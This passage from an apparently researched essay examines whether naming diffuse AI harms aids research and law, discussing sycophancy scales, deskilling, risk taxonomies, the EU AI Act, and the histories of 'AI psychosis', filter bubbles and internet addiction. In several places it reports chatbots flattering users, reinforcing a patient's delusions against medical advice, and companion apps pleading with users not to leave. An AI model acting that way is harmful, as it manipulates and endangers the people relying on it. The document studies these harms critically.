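*The Social Sycophancy Scale* partly passes this test. People rated chatbots on eight statements, and in one sample the overall score correlated at 0.47 with how agreeable the chatbot seemed and at 0.32 with how empathetic it seemed. Those correlations are low enough to suggest that sycophancy is separate from both. But two of the scale's three parts had opposite relationships with trust. People trusted a chatbot less if it seemed eager to flatter (−0.26) and more if it seemed excited to talk (0.24), while the overall score had almost no relationship with trust. The scale might measure harm better without the statements about excitement.

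### Does it predict anything bad?

A year later, the researcher asks the same 1,000 people whether they regret a major decision. Of the quarter who relied most on AI advice, 30% do, compared with 20% of the quarter who relied on it least. The merged measure therefore predicts an important outcome, regret over major decisions.

Few studies of AI harms show whether a name picks out one real harm. Most of the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review surveyed people only once. Several found that people who scored high for dependence were also more depressed, but a single survey cannot show which came first. One study measured dependence partly with questions about anxiety over AI, then tested whether dependence was related to that anxiety. The overlap made it almost certain that the study would find a relationship.

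### Would it have happened anyway?

People who rely heavily on AI advice may make worse decisions for some other reason, such as having few friends to ask. To test this, the researcher randomly assigns 2,000 people to keep their assistants or give them up for a year. At the end, 25% of those with an assistant regret a major decision, compared with 24% of those without.

The trial neither showed that AI did harm nor ruled it out, because its result is compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer regrets to 5 points more. People who relied on AI advice may have been the ones who would have chosen badly anyway.

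The baseline also has to be credible. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* describes earlier work by Cheng and colleagues that compared models' answers with human ones, some of them from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The models scored higher than people on all five flattering behaviours measured. This comparison is much better than none, but strangers on that forum have little reason to be kind. Someone who gave up their chatbot might ask a friend instead, and the friend might flatter them too.

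### Why accumulation is hard to detect

Suppose a year with an assistant makes people less patient, with an effect size of *d* = 0.05. That is a quarter of the effect in the earlier example about apologies, but it could still matter across millions of users. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. With *d* = 0.05, the formula gives about 6,300 people per group, or 12,600 in total. None of the companion chatbot trials discussed earlier had more than about 2,000 people or lasted longer than four weeks.

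Smaller trials also tend to mislead. A trial with 400 people per group would have only about an 11% chance of detecting this effect. Its estimate would have to be at least 0.14, nearly three times the true figure, to be statistically significant. If many teams ran trials of this size, most would find no significant effect and a few would publish alarming overestimates.

Researchers need fewer participants if they measure everyone's patience beforehand. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.7, about 3,200 people per group are enough. But if half of the people who agreed to avoid AI use it as much as everyone else, the difference between the groups falls to 0.025, and the trial needs about 25,000 people per group.

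A successful trial of this kind would not be enough to show that the harm accumulates, because researchers would also have to measure people several times and find that the effect grew. If the effect doubled from 0.05 after a month to 0.10 after a year, the increase would be only 0.05.

### Trials, field studies and simulated users

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare three ways of studying people who use AI over long periods.

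| Method | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Isolates the effect of one feature, such as flattery | People drop out, act differently when they know researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study | Covers ordinary use by many kinds of people | Outside events may explain a change, and companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Explores dangerous conversations without exposing anyone to them | The simulations become unrealistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks missing from the model's training data |

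Simulations are the weakest evidence for these harms because simulated users can't lose skills or neglect friends. They may still help researchers decide what to look for. A large AI company could combine the strengths of the other two methods by recruiting 20,000 volunteers from among its users, switching off one feature, such as memory, for a random half of them, and surveying everyone for a year. The company would have to publish the results even if they made it look bad.

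Timing matters as well as numbers. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may be curiosity about the subject, but one a week for ten weeks is more worrying. Someone who saw only one of the weekly conversations would miss the pattern. A program that tried to estimate mood from messages could also miss it, because people do not always write about how they feel.

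The paper also lists ten long-term risks in a table, with a reason why each is hard to see in a single session. For example, skills fade through lack of practice, and a manipulative system could apply slight pressure over many conversations. These reasons are plausible, but the table is better read as a list of hypotheses than as a list of findings. One entry is "ideological convergence", meaning that people's views become more alike. The works cited for it include the experiments with biased autocomplete, which measured a shift in opinion after a short task, and a paper about language models polarising online political discussion, which is nearly the opposite of convergence. Another entry combines emotional dependence with the displacement of friends, although a person can experience either without the other.

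### What does "harm" refer to?

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* that AI researchers use "harm" variously for what a system does, its effect on people, and wider effects on society. "Homogenization" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can refer to a chatbot's answers, its users' essays or a whole culture.

Corvi and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of language between a speech act, such as asking someone to pass the salt, and its effect, such as the listener passing it. They likewise separate a model's stereotyping sentence from its effects, and reserve "harm" for the effects.

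An earlier list of harms included people becoming less able to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this by reading a model's answers. Researchers would have to follow people's behaviour over time under different conditions. The same is true of all five diffuse harms discussed here, although much of the published evidence consists of models' answers.

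Their definition does not fully separate the two, though. They count reinforcing a harmful social hierarchy as an effect that happens as soon as a model produces the sentence, so by their definition a stereotype could do harm before anyone reads it.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, show how much a precise claim has to specify. "Erasure" usually means failing to represent a group or its knowledge, but existing definitions are either very broad or tied to one kind of system. They ask researchers to state six things:

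- who or what the system erases
- where the erasure appears, such as in a summary
- which unjust pattern it repeats
- what information the output should reflect
- what a better output would look like
- how the actual output gives the subject less emphasis than the better one

Suppose an AI summary of a meeting leaves out the only woman who spoke. That could be erasure, because a better summary would have included her and because people have often overlooked women's contributions at work. Leaving out her nationality would not be erasure if nobody mentioned it at the meeting.

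Most claims about AI harms need a baseline, which is the better result that the actual one is compared with. For a claim that an AI system has deskilled doctors, the baseline would be how well the same doctors would now perform if they had never used it.

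## Does the lack of a name keep a harm out of research and law?

The lack of a name is probably only a small part of what keeps a harm out of research and law. Deskilling has had a name for decades, yet leading AI conferences had published almost nothing about it by the end of 2025. Still, a name that identifies one real harm should make that harm easier to report, study and regulate.

### The case for naming

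According to Data & Society's *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* (2023), people can defend themselves against algorithmic harms only to the extent that they can describe them, and the usual vocabulary covers little beyond surveillance, bias and opacity. Data & Society, a research institute, held a workshop in 2022 to look for harms outside this vocabulary.

A shared name would let people report cases. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that the public often fails to report AI harms because it knows little about them. They also point out that the two main databases of AI incidents define harms differently, which makes their records inconsistent.

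A shared name would also help researchers find each other's work. A doctor may write about "deskilling", a computer scientist about "skill formation" and an economist about "learning". Anyone who searches for only one of these terms will miss work that uses the others.

Funders and regulators need categories too. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI risks into 24 categories and suggests that companies use them as a checklist when they review a design. Reviewers can easily forget a harm that isn't on the checklist.

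These claims are plausible, but they rest mostly on argument. Abercrombie and colleagues explain the purpose of their categories but do not report what happened when people used them.

### Ten papers in 18,000

The best evidence of neglect comes from a survey that Chalkidis and Søgaard published in May 2026. It covers technical reports, system cards and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They searched these for keywords and read the passages to check that each word had the relevant meaning. They counted any discussion of a risk, even if the company had done nothing about it. Companies discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start and paid more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in 2024 and 2025, but they wrote very little about deskilling, addiction or other threats to users' minds.

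Chalkidis and Søgaard then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language processing conferences, which are among the most prestigious in AI. These conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten were about threats to cognition and mental health, and none were about deskilling. One of the two papers they found on addiction proposed a way for online platforms to suggest breaks to users.

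A keyword search can miss papers that describe a harm in different words, so it works worst for harms whose names are unsettled. The published list has three entries for deskilling, "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". None of them appears in the titles *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* or *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, though both papers are about people doing worse without help. The list has no entry for homogenization or preference shaping.

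The search could also count irrelevant papers, since "dependence" is an ordinary word in statistics. Chalkidis and Søgaard used narrower terms for the conference papers to reduce this problem, but there were too many papers to check by hand.

These errors probably don't change the overall result. Even if the search found only one relevant paper in ten, the true total would be 100, about 5% of the number of safety papers.

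The choice of sources matters more. Much of the research on deskilling appears in medical, educational and psychological journals, which the survey did not search. OpenAI's study with MIT of emotional conversations with ChatGPT was a separate paper, so a search of documents about particular models would miss it. The survey also stops at the end of 2025, before many of the best experiments on lost skills came out. It therefore shows only that one influential group of researchers neglected these harms.

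### Is the missing name to blame?

If a name were enough to attract research, AI conferences should have published something on deskilling by 2025.

Researchers can study a harm before it has an accepted name. For example, they have studied how friends can seem less satisfying after conversations with an agreeable chatbot, an effect that still has no accepted term. A name may matter more later, when someone wants to find all the earlier studies and combine their results.

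Even if named harms received more research, it would be hard to tell whether the name or the research came first. Researchers often coin a term in the same paper that reports the first experiments, as Shaw and Nave did with "cognitive surrender". A better test would have readers sort papers by what the researchers measured, ignoring the terms they used. If studies of one harm became more common after its name spread, while studies of a similar unnamed harm did not, the name probably helped.

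Chalkidis and Søgaard do not blame the lack of a name. They offer five other explanations, which they admit rest heavily on their own impressions:

- Companies concentrate on risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination.
- Companies have a financial reason to make answers useful and trustworthy, but none to persuade people to use their products less.
- A violent or sexual answer is visible on the screen, whereas damage to a user's mind is hard to identify early.
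- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and datasets for detecting toxic text already exist.
- Academics tend to follow the industry's interests, because companies have more money and computing power and have hired many of the best researchers.

Factual errors were among the most studied risks in the survey. Financial incentives explain this attention better than regulation or visibility does, since customers want correct answers. The law does not generally require chatbots' answers to be true, and Chalkidis and Søgaard themselves say that errors can be hard to identify.

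Incentives are a less convincing explanation for academics, who lose nothing if people use chatbots less. The difficulty of the research may matter more for them. A small team can test a model on thousands of prompts in a day, but detecting a slight change in users can take a year and thousands of volunteers. Medical researchers may have made more progress on deskilling partly because hospitals already record how often doctors find growths during a colonoscopy. AI researchers would still lack such records if these harms had names.

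### Do lists of AI risks supply the missing categories?

The March 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository, an MIT database, combines 1,725 risks from 74 lists and frameworks. Slattery and colleagues built it partly because people use the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens.

Abercrombie and colleagues started from events instead of existing lists. More than 25 volunteers drew on over 1,500 documented incidents and issues to define nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. They tested their definitions by labelling 39 incidents and looking for disagreements.

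The matches in this table are approximate, but all five diffuse harms fit somewhere in the MIT database, and most also fit somewhere in the other list.

| Harm | Closest category in the MIT database | Share of the 74 documents that mention this category | Closest category in Abercrombie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference shaping | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | Coercion/manipulation |
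| Homogenization | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | No close match |
| Deskilling | Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | Loss of creativity/critical thinking |
| Damaged relationships | Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | Alienation/isolation |
| Many small untruths | False or misleading information | 37% | Information degradation |

By comparison, 63% of the documents mention unfair discrimination and 60% mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

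The MIT categories are too broad to replace names. Preference shaping and deskilling are in the same category as companies handing control to AI systems, so the 34% figure does not show how many documents mention lost skills. Homogenization is in the same category as copyright disputes and artists' lost income. The database also excludes documents about a single kind of risk, so it would leave out a paper only on deskilling.

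The two lists also use similar words differently. Abercrombie and colleagues define "over-reliance" as an obsessive belief in a system's accuracy or other qualities. The MIT "overreliance" category includes emotional dependence and weaker ties between people. A regulator who added up cases from both would be counting different things. Neither team had tested whether people outside it could apply the categories consistently.

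A list based on incidents is also likely to miss diffuse harms. Abercrombie and colleagues count a harm as "actual" only when a public source explicitly reports that it happened. A newspaper may report that a lawyer cited invented cases, but it is unlikely to report that a particular programmer has slowly become worse at finding bugs.

Having a category does not guarantee that a harm gets priority. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the 24 risks in the MIT database. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came 8th when the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th when they rated severity. Some of the difference may come from who answered, because experts could choose any risk as a concern but rated severity only in their own areas of expertise.

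The severity scale may also have been a poor fit. Its top level covered harms such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The scale had levels for intangible harms too, but Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have focused on whatever was easiest to quantify. It had no place for harm to an AI system, so the experts struggled to rate "AI welfare", one of the 24 named risks, and the researchers left it out of their main charts.

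Some evidence suggests that including a harm on a list helps it get attention. Only 16% of the documents in the MIT database mention pollution of the information ecosystem and the loss of a shared reality. When Saeri and colleagues showed experts a list that included this risk, 21.6% chose it as a top concern, tying it for fourth place. Some of them might not have thought of it without the list.

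### Can the law reach a harm without a name?

Laws often use general words, so a harm does not need its own name to be illegal. Women were suing over sexual harassment before it had that name, though most of them lost at first.

The European Union's AI Act has a similarly general prohibition on manipulation. As Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, a system breaks this rule only if it meets every condition:

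- It uses subliminal or manipulative techniques.
- These significantly distort people's behaviour and affect their ability to make decisions.
- Significant harm is reasonably likely to follow.

None of these conditions mentions a particular harm, so the prohibition could in principle cover preference shaping. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that manipulates people in a way likely to cause significant harm. The company behind it is expected to prevent this before release, for instance by making the design safer or giving users more control.

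Most diffuse harms would fail at least one condition, and better names would not change the result in these two cases. A companion app that sends pleading messages to keep its user from leaving uses a manipulative technique, but a slightly longer conversation is not a significant harm. A student who never learns algebra because an assistant did all the homework may be seriously harmed, but the assistant did not manipulate anybody if it openly did what the student asked.

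Small effects that add up can meet the Act's threshold of significant harm. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, refer to harms that accumulate over time and state that a company need not have intended the harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard are therefore probably too quick to conclude that the Act excludes addiction because companies do not intend it. But a regulator would have to show that the company's technique was manipulative and that significant harm was likely, and the evidence on companion chatbots is not yet strong enough for that.

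Regulators also tend to choose more obvious examples. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions chatbots that encourage self-harm or violence. Companies have good reason to contest less clear cases, since fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Enforcement is also split among many authorities, which might disagree about how much lost skill or changed opinion is "significant". An agreed name with a standard measure could help them decide consistently.

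The European Commission notes that a practice the AI Act permits can still be illegal under consumer or data protection law. Consumer law may be a better way to challenge the companion app, because it already deals with unfair pressure on customers.

A specific name is more useful when lawmakers want to write a new rule. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that only China had rules that directly addressed AI addiction. The measures they describe include limits on time spent with a chatbot and reminders that it is not a person. "Addiction" is a questionable name for this harm, but it suggests an obvious remedy, unlike "loss of human agency and autonomy."

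Deskilling already has a name, but a more precise category could still make it easier to track. If hospitals added "could not complete the task without AI" to their incident forms, staff could report cases and regulators could compare hospitals. But the reports would not show whether AI had caused the failures, and hospitals would need a reason to collect figures that might embarrass them.

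## Can naming a harm before it is proved distort research?

Naming a harm before it is proved can distort research, mainly when the name includes a cause that nobody has tested. Researchers may then collect cases of the named thing without asking whether it exists. But early names have also brought data, money and sometimes treatment, as the histories of "AI psychosis", "filter bubble" and "internet addiction" show.

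### How a name can mislead researchers

One mistake is reification, treating a label as if it were a thing somebody had discovered. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, warn that psychiatrists could do this with AI psychosis based on anecdotes. Once a condition has a name, researchers can write a questionnaire for it, count the people with high scores and publish a prevalence without showing that the condition is real.

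A name can also come to cover too much. *Concept Creep* (Haslam, 2016) describes how psychology's terms for harm have spread to milder cases, as with "depression", and to new kinds of case. "Addiction", for instance, once referred mostly to drugs and now includes gambling. If severe and mild cases share a name, the harm looks common because of the mild cases and dangerous because of the severe ones.

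People may also change in response to being classified, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality. The first patients of the modern wave had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, as patients and therapists learned what the condition was supposed to look like. Au Yeung and colleagues worry that people will interpret their own experiences through a label they found online or one a chatbot suggested.

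The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a US senator who feared that governments would use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents with great accuracy. Sharma thinks these systems cannot validly read emotions at all, so the warning supports the manufacturers' claims and draws attention away from people the systems misjudge in job interviews.

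Finally, a new name may belong to a recurring panic. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben divides such panics into four stages:

1. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology.
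2. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory to carry over from the previous technology.
4. Before they have made much progress, another technology arrives and the cycle restarts.

This history is a good reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that any particular worry is wrong. People were right to worry about cigarettes and leaded petrol. A worry can also fade without having been mistaken. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people who had experienced a technology while growing up were less likely to think it corrupts the young. This may be because they know it is harmless or because they can't imagine life without it.

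### AI psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with shared reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard made the fairly modest suggestion in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people already prone to psychosis.

In 2025, newspapers and magazines began to report on chatbot users who believed they had uncovered hidden truths about the universe, or that a chatbot was conscious or in love with them. Journalists often called this "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis". That September, the academic paper *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used the term "AI psychosis". It cited a review that had found 17 possible cases in the media, but cautioned that these were not clinically validated.

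Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, make several objections to the term "AI psychosis", including that it covers too much. *The Psychogenic Machine* defined it as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological symptoms after intense or prolonged use of AI. That definition would include a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps badly but still knows what is real.

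They also doubt that the condition is new. Delusions have long borrowed from the technology of their time. In 1810 a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. Au Yeung and colleagues accept that delusions about technology are not new, but think it is arguably new for technology to help a person build and elaborate a delusion, as a chatbot can. That difference seems important, but it concerns how a delusion develops and may not make the result a separate illness.

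The most serious objection is that a name can present one possible contributor as the cause. Nielsen and Osler compare "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", which would make the same mistake. Some people will become psychotic while using a chatbot even if it has no effect on them. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, according to a 2019 review by Jongsma and colleagues. That rate would amount to more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025.

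OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure is alarming, but nobody knows how many of these people would have been ill anyway.

### What the medical records show

The largest American study so far is Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. Among patients with a psychotic disorder, 73 had notes that mentioned AI in a relevant way. The researchers sorted them into three groups:

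| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 patients in the first group were 0.013% of everyone who had received care. The true share could be much higher, because patients counted only if a clinician had written down their chatbot use.

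Bergson and colleagues then classified the chatbot's role in these 28 cases. In 18 it seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and in six it was the subject of the delusion. Only three seemed to be cases where it set off symptoms in someone previously healthy, which is what many people probably imagine when they hear "AI psychosis". These results fit Østergaard's original hypothesis better than they fit the popular name.

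The study can't establish causation. Its first category is chatbot use that worsened psychosis, so the raters had to judge from clinicians' notes that worsening had occurred before they could count a case. Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after the release of GPT-4o, an unusually sycophantic model, but so does more than half of the study period. By then, more people were also using chatbots, and more clinicians had heard of AI psychosis.

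Individual cases can be just as hard to interpret. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The chatbot made the situation worse, but he had also taken drugs, and the doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause.

The name "AI psychosis" has probably done some good already. Au Yeung and colleagues credit public discussion of the subject with encouraging companies to add safeguards and pay for research. In December 2025, American attorneys general wrote to leading AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" output, and in 2026 the British charity Mind began a year-long commission on AI and mental health. But several deaths and lawsuits were also in the news at the time, and they would have attracted attention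 under any name.

It is too early to say how much research the name "AI psychosis" has wasted, but there is far more theory than data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included 119 articles, of which seven were about AI psychosis. Six of those were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on written scenarios. The name may also hide other problems. Au Yeung and colleagues mention chatbots that confirm an anorexic person's beliefs about weight, or that endlessly reassure someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. People who fear being called psychotic may not tell a doctor about their conversations with chatbots.

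The term "AI psychosis" is spreading to much milder experiences. In October 2026, Elon Musk said he had experienced it about half a dozen times in the past year, according to 24tv.ua's *Илон Маск заявил, что пережил "психоз от ИИ" шесть раз за год*. He said this in a conversation partly about his reaction to AI-generated music.

Researchers have partly corrected the name. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, write about "AI-associated delusions", which fits the reported cases better because they rarely involve hallucinations or disordered speech. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses "AI delusions" because it refers to a symptom, not a diagnosis. Au Yeung, who also led *The Psychogenic Machine*, now uses "AI-associated psychosis" to avoid asserting a cause. Nielsen and Osler propose "existential drift" for a different harm,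 also unproven, in which a person's hold on shared reality gradually loosens, with or without psychosis.

### Filter bubbles

The internet activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" with a 2011 book of that name. In 2010, during BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got news about the spill and the other got information for investors. Pariser feared that algorithms would increasingly show people only what they already agreed with, without people choosing this or even knowing about it.

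This fear combines the claims that algorithms give people different information, that they remove opposing views, and that people's opinions change as a result. Researchers have since tested all three.

Google's results varied less between users than the BP story suggests. In 2013 Hannak and colleagues compared what different people saw for the same searches and found that, on average, 11.7% of results differed because of personalisation. Much of this variation came from the user's location.

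Algorithms removed some opposing views, but not many. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American Facebook users who had stated their politics. Facebook's ranking reduced the news they saw from the other side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals. The users' choice of friends had a larger effect. All three researchers worked for Facebook, and people who state their politics on a profile may be unusual. But Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), who did not rely on Facebook's data, also found mixed effects when they studied the browsing of 50,000 Americans. Articles that people reached through social media or search were more politically segregated than those they reached by going straight to a news site, but these routes also exposed people to more articles from the side they liked less.

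The best test of the third claim took place around the 2020 American election. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, found that the median Facebook user got about half of their content from like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side. For three months they cut the like-minded content by roughly a third for a random group within a sample of 23,377 users. The cut had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

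People see a lot of agreeable content, but algorithms are only part of the reason, and there is little sign that it changes their opinions in the short run. Three months is too short to rule out a diffuse effect, and people who had already used Facebook for ten years might not change much when their feeds did.

The name "filter bubble" helped turn a vague worry into claims that researchers could test, and it probably put pressure on companies to share data. Its main drawback was that it directed attention to the wrong cause. If people mostly choose their own one-sided news, adjusting an algorithm won't change much. The term was also criti-hype, because it credited technology companies with the power over people's minds that they were trying to sell to advertisers. Researchers have largely corrected the claim, but the public still uses the original name, which implies that the algorithm is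 to blame.

### Internet addiction

"Internet addiction disorder" began as a joke in 1995, when the New York psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg posted a parody of the DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. The listed symptoms included "voluntary or involuntary typing movements of the fingers". People wrote back saying they had the disorder. Goldberg thought people could overdo anything and that calling this a disorder was a mistake.

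In a 1998 study of internet addiction, the psychologist Kimberly Young adapted eight questions from the criteria for pathological gambling and classified anyone who answered yes to at least five as dependent on the internet. Of 496 people, 396 (80%) qualified. But Young had recruited some of them from online support groups for internet addiction and others through searches for that phrase, so her use of the name had helped select people who seemed to confirm the condition.

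A 2014 review by Kuss and colleagues found rates of internet addiction among adolescents ranging from 0.8% in Italy to 26.7% in Hong Kong. Some of the difference may be real, but researchers also used different questionnaires and cut-offs. "The internet" was also too broad a category to study as a single exposure, since one teenager might spend the night gambling online and another talking to friends.

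Teenagers suffered the worst harm. In China, parents sent children to camps and clinics that promised to cure internet addiction, sometimes with electric shocks. In 2009 a boy died after a beating at one camp, and the health ministry told hospitals to stop using shocks to treat internet addiction. The label allowed the camps to present what they did as treatment, though it did not make anyone beat a child.

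Psychiatrists eventually narrowed the term. The 2013 edition of the DSM included "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further study. In 2019 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a new International Classification of Diseases, which lists "gaming disorder" as a diagnosis. To be diagnosed, a person must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continued despite the harm. The problem must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least a year, so someone who plays for six hours a day without such impairment does not qualify.

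Even this narrower diagnosis is disputed. In 2017 Aarseth and more than twenty other researchers objected that the evidence was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that a diagnosis would stigmatise healthy players. Some critics think that heavy gaming is often a way of coping with depression or anxiety, so treating the gaming might miss the illness. Supporters, including Rumpf and colleagues (2018), replied that clinics were already seeing people who needed help, and that health services struggle to treat a condition they do not recognise.

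The history of gaming disorder gives both sides some support. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 people in four countries and estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of the population might qualify for a diagnosis of internet gaming disorder. That is far below the more alarming figures for internet addiction, but it is still a lot of people, and England's health service opened a specialist clinic for them in 2019. Au Yeung and colleagues cite gaming disorder as a precedent for recognising AI psychosis, arguing that the diagnosis made people more aware of problem gaming. The precedent is also a warning, because psychiatrists took 18 years to get from Goldberg's joke to a narrower proposal.

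### Who gains from waiting?

The strongest argument for naming a harm early is that companies may profit while everyone else waits for proof. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". AI companies are in a similar position to the extent that they hold most of the records researchers would need.

Delay can also make a harm harder to fix. Orben, although critical of technology panics, cites David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are apparent, society has adapted to it and changing it is slow and expensive. If a whole generation has learned to write with an AI assistant, schools cannot easily return to teaching writing without one.

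Nielsen and Osler see some value in the name they criticise, because where regulation is weak, a striking term like "AI psychosis" may be one of the few ways to hold companies to account. But they also show how little this can achieve, citing OpenAI, which made ChatGPT less agreeable after an outcry over sycophancy, then made it friendlier again within weeks because users complained that it was cold.

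Names can also be revised. In 1982 some doctors and journalists called a new illness "gay-related immune deficiency". The name pointed to the wrong cause and stigmatised gay men, and later that year American health officials adopted "AIDS". Waiting to name the illness until somebody had found the virus would have been much worse. However, officials could correct the name quickly because they were tracking cases and soon found patients who were not gay, whereas nobody was tracking internet addiction in this way.

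These are good arguments for investigating a suspected harm early, and perhaps for taking cheap precautions, but weaker ones for putting a cause in the harm's name. A regulator could just as well require companies to report delusional conversations under the name "AI-associated delusions". A causal name can even help the companies. If a good study found that chatbots rarely make healthy people psychotic, a company could call AI psychosis a myth, and people whose existing illness a chatbot had worsened would find it harder to be taken seriously.

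### How to name something provisionally

The easiest compromise is to attach a caveat to the name. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use "AI psychosis" strictly as a descriptive label. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, call "AI-induced psychosis" a working construct, not a validated condition. Such caveats are honest, but people repeat names without them. Bergson and colleagues wrote that their design could not establish causation, yet Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) called what they studied "AI-induced psychosis".

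A name like "AI-associated delusions" is safer because it doesn't imply that AI is the cause. Such names are less memorable, though, and "associated" is easy to drop or misread. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, group AI-induced and AI-associated psychosis under the label "AI psychosis", which removes the distinction. A descriptive name also needs a definition. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest a Delphi process, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. The panel would include psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have had the experience.

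Researchers could also state in advance what would make them drop a name. For AI psychosis, they might agree to abandon any causal wording if a study followed people for three years and found that heavy chatbot users were no more likely to develop delusions, or have existing ones get worse, than similar people who used chatbots little. The study would have to be big enough to detect an effect worth worrying about. This agreement would not bind journalists, but it would give editors and funders a reason to stop supporting work on a failed idea. The DSM's category of conditions for further study is a weaker version of this, since it marks a diagnosis as unproven but sets no date or test for removing it.

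The most useful compromise for research is to name the exposure and its supposed effect separately. Suppose a clinic sees 500 people in a first psychotic episode, 100 of whom had been talking to a chatbot for hours a day. If it records those 100 as cases of "AI psychosis", it assumes that chatbots contributed. If it records heavy chatbot use and psychosis separately, it can compare these patients with 500 similar people who are not psychotic. If 100 of those are also heavy users, there is no sign that chatbots made a difference. If only 40 are, heavy use is more common among the patients, though early symptoms might have led them to use chatbots more.

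Bergson and colleagues partly separated chatbot use from harm by distinguishing patients who had used a chatbot from those who only had delusions about AI. *Long-term Measurements* recommends a similar approach for all long-term effects of chatbots, treating the chatbot as an intervention and separately measuring what happens to people. This would have helped research on filter bubbles, where personalised feeds and political hostility are distinct, and on internet addiction, where hours online were a poor indicator of who had lost control.

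Separate names are unlikely to satisfy campaigners or the press, who need one phrase for what is wrong. They will probably keep saying "AI psychosis" whatever psychiatrists decide. Clinicians can still ask new patients how they use chatbots, as they already ask about drugs, and record the answer without deciding what caused the illness.
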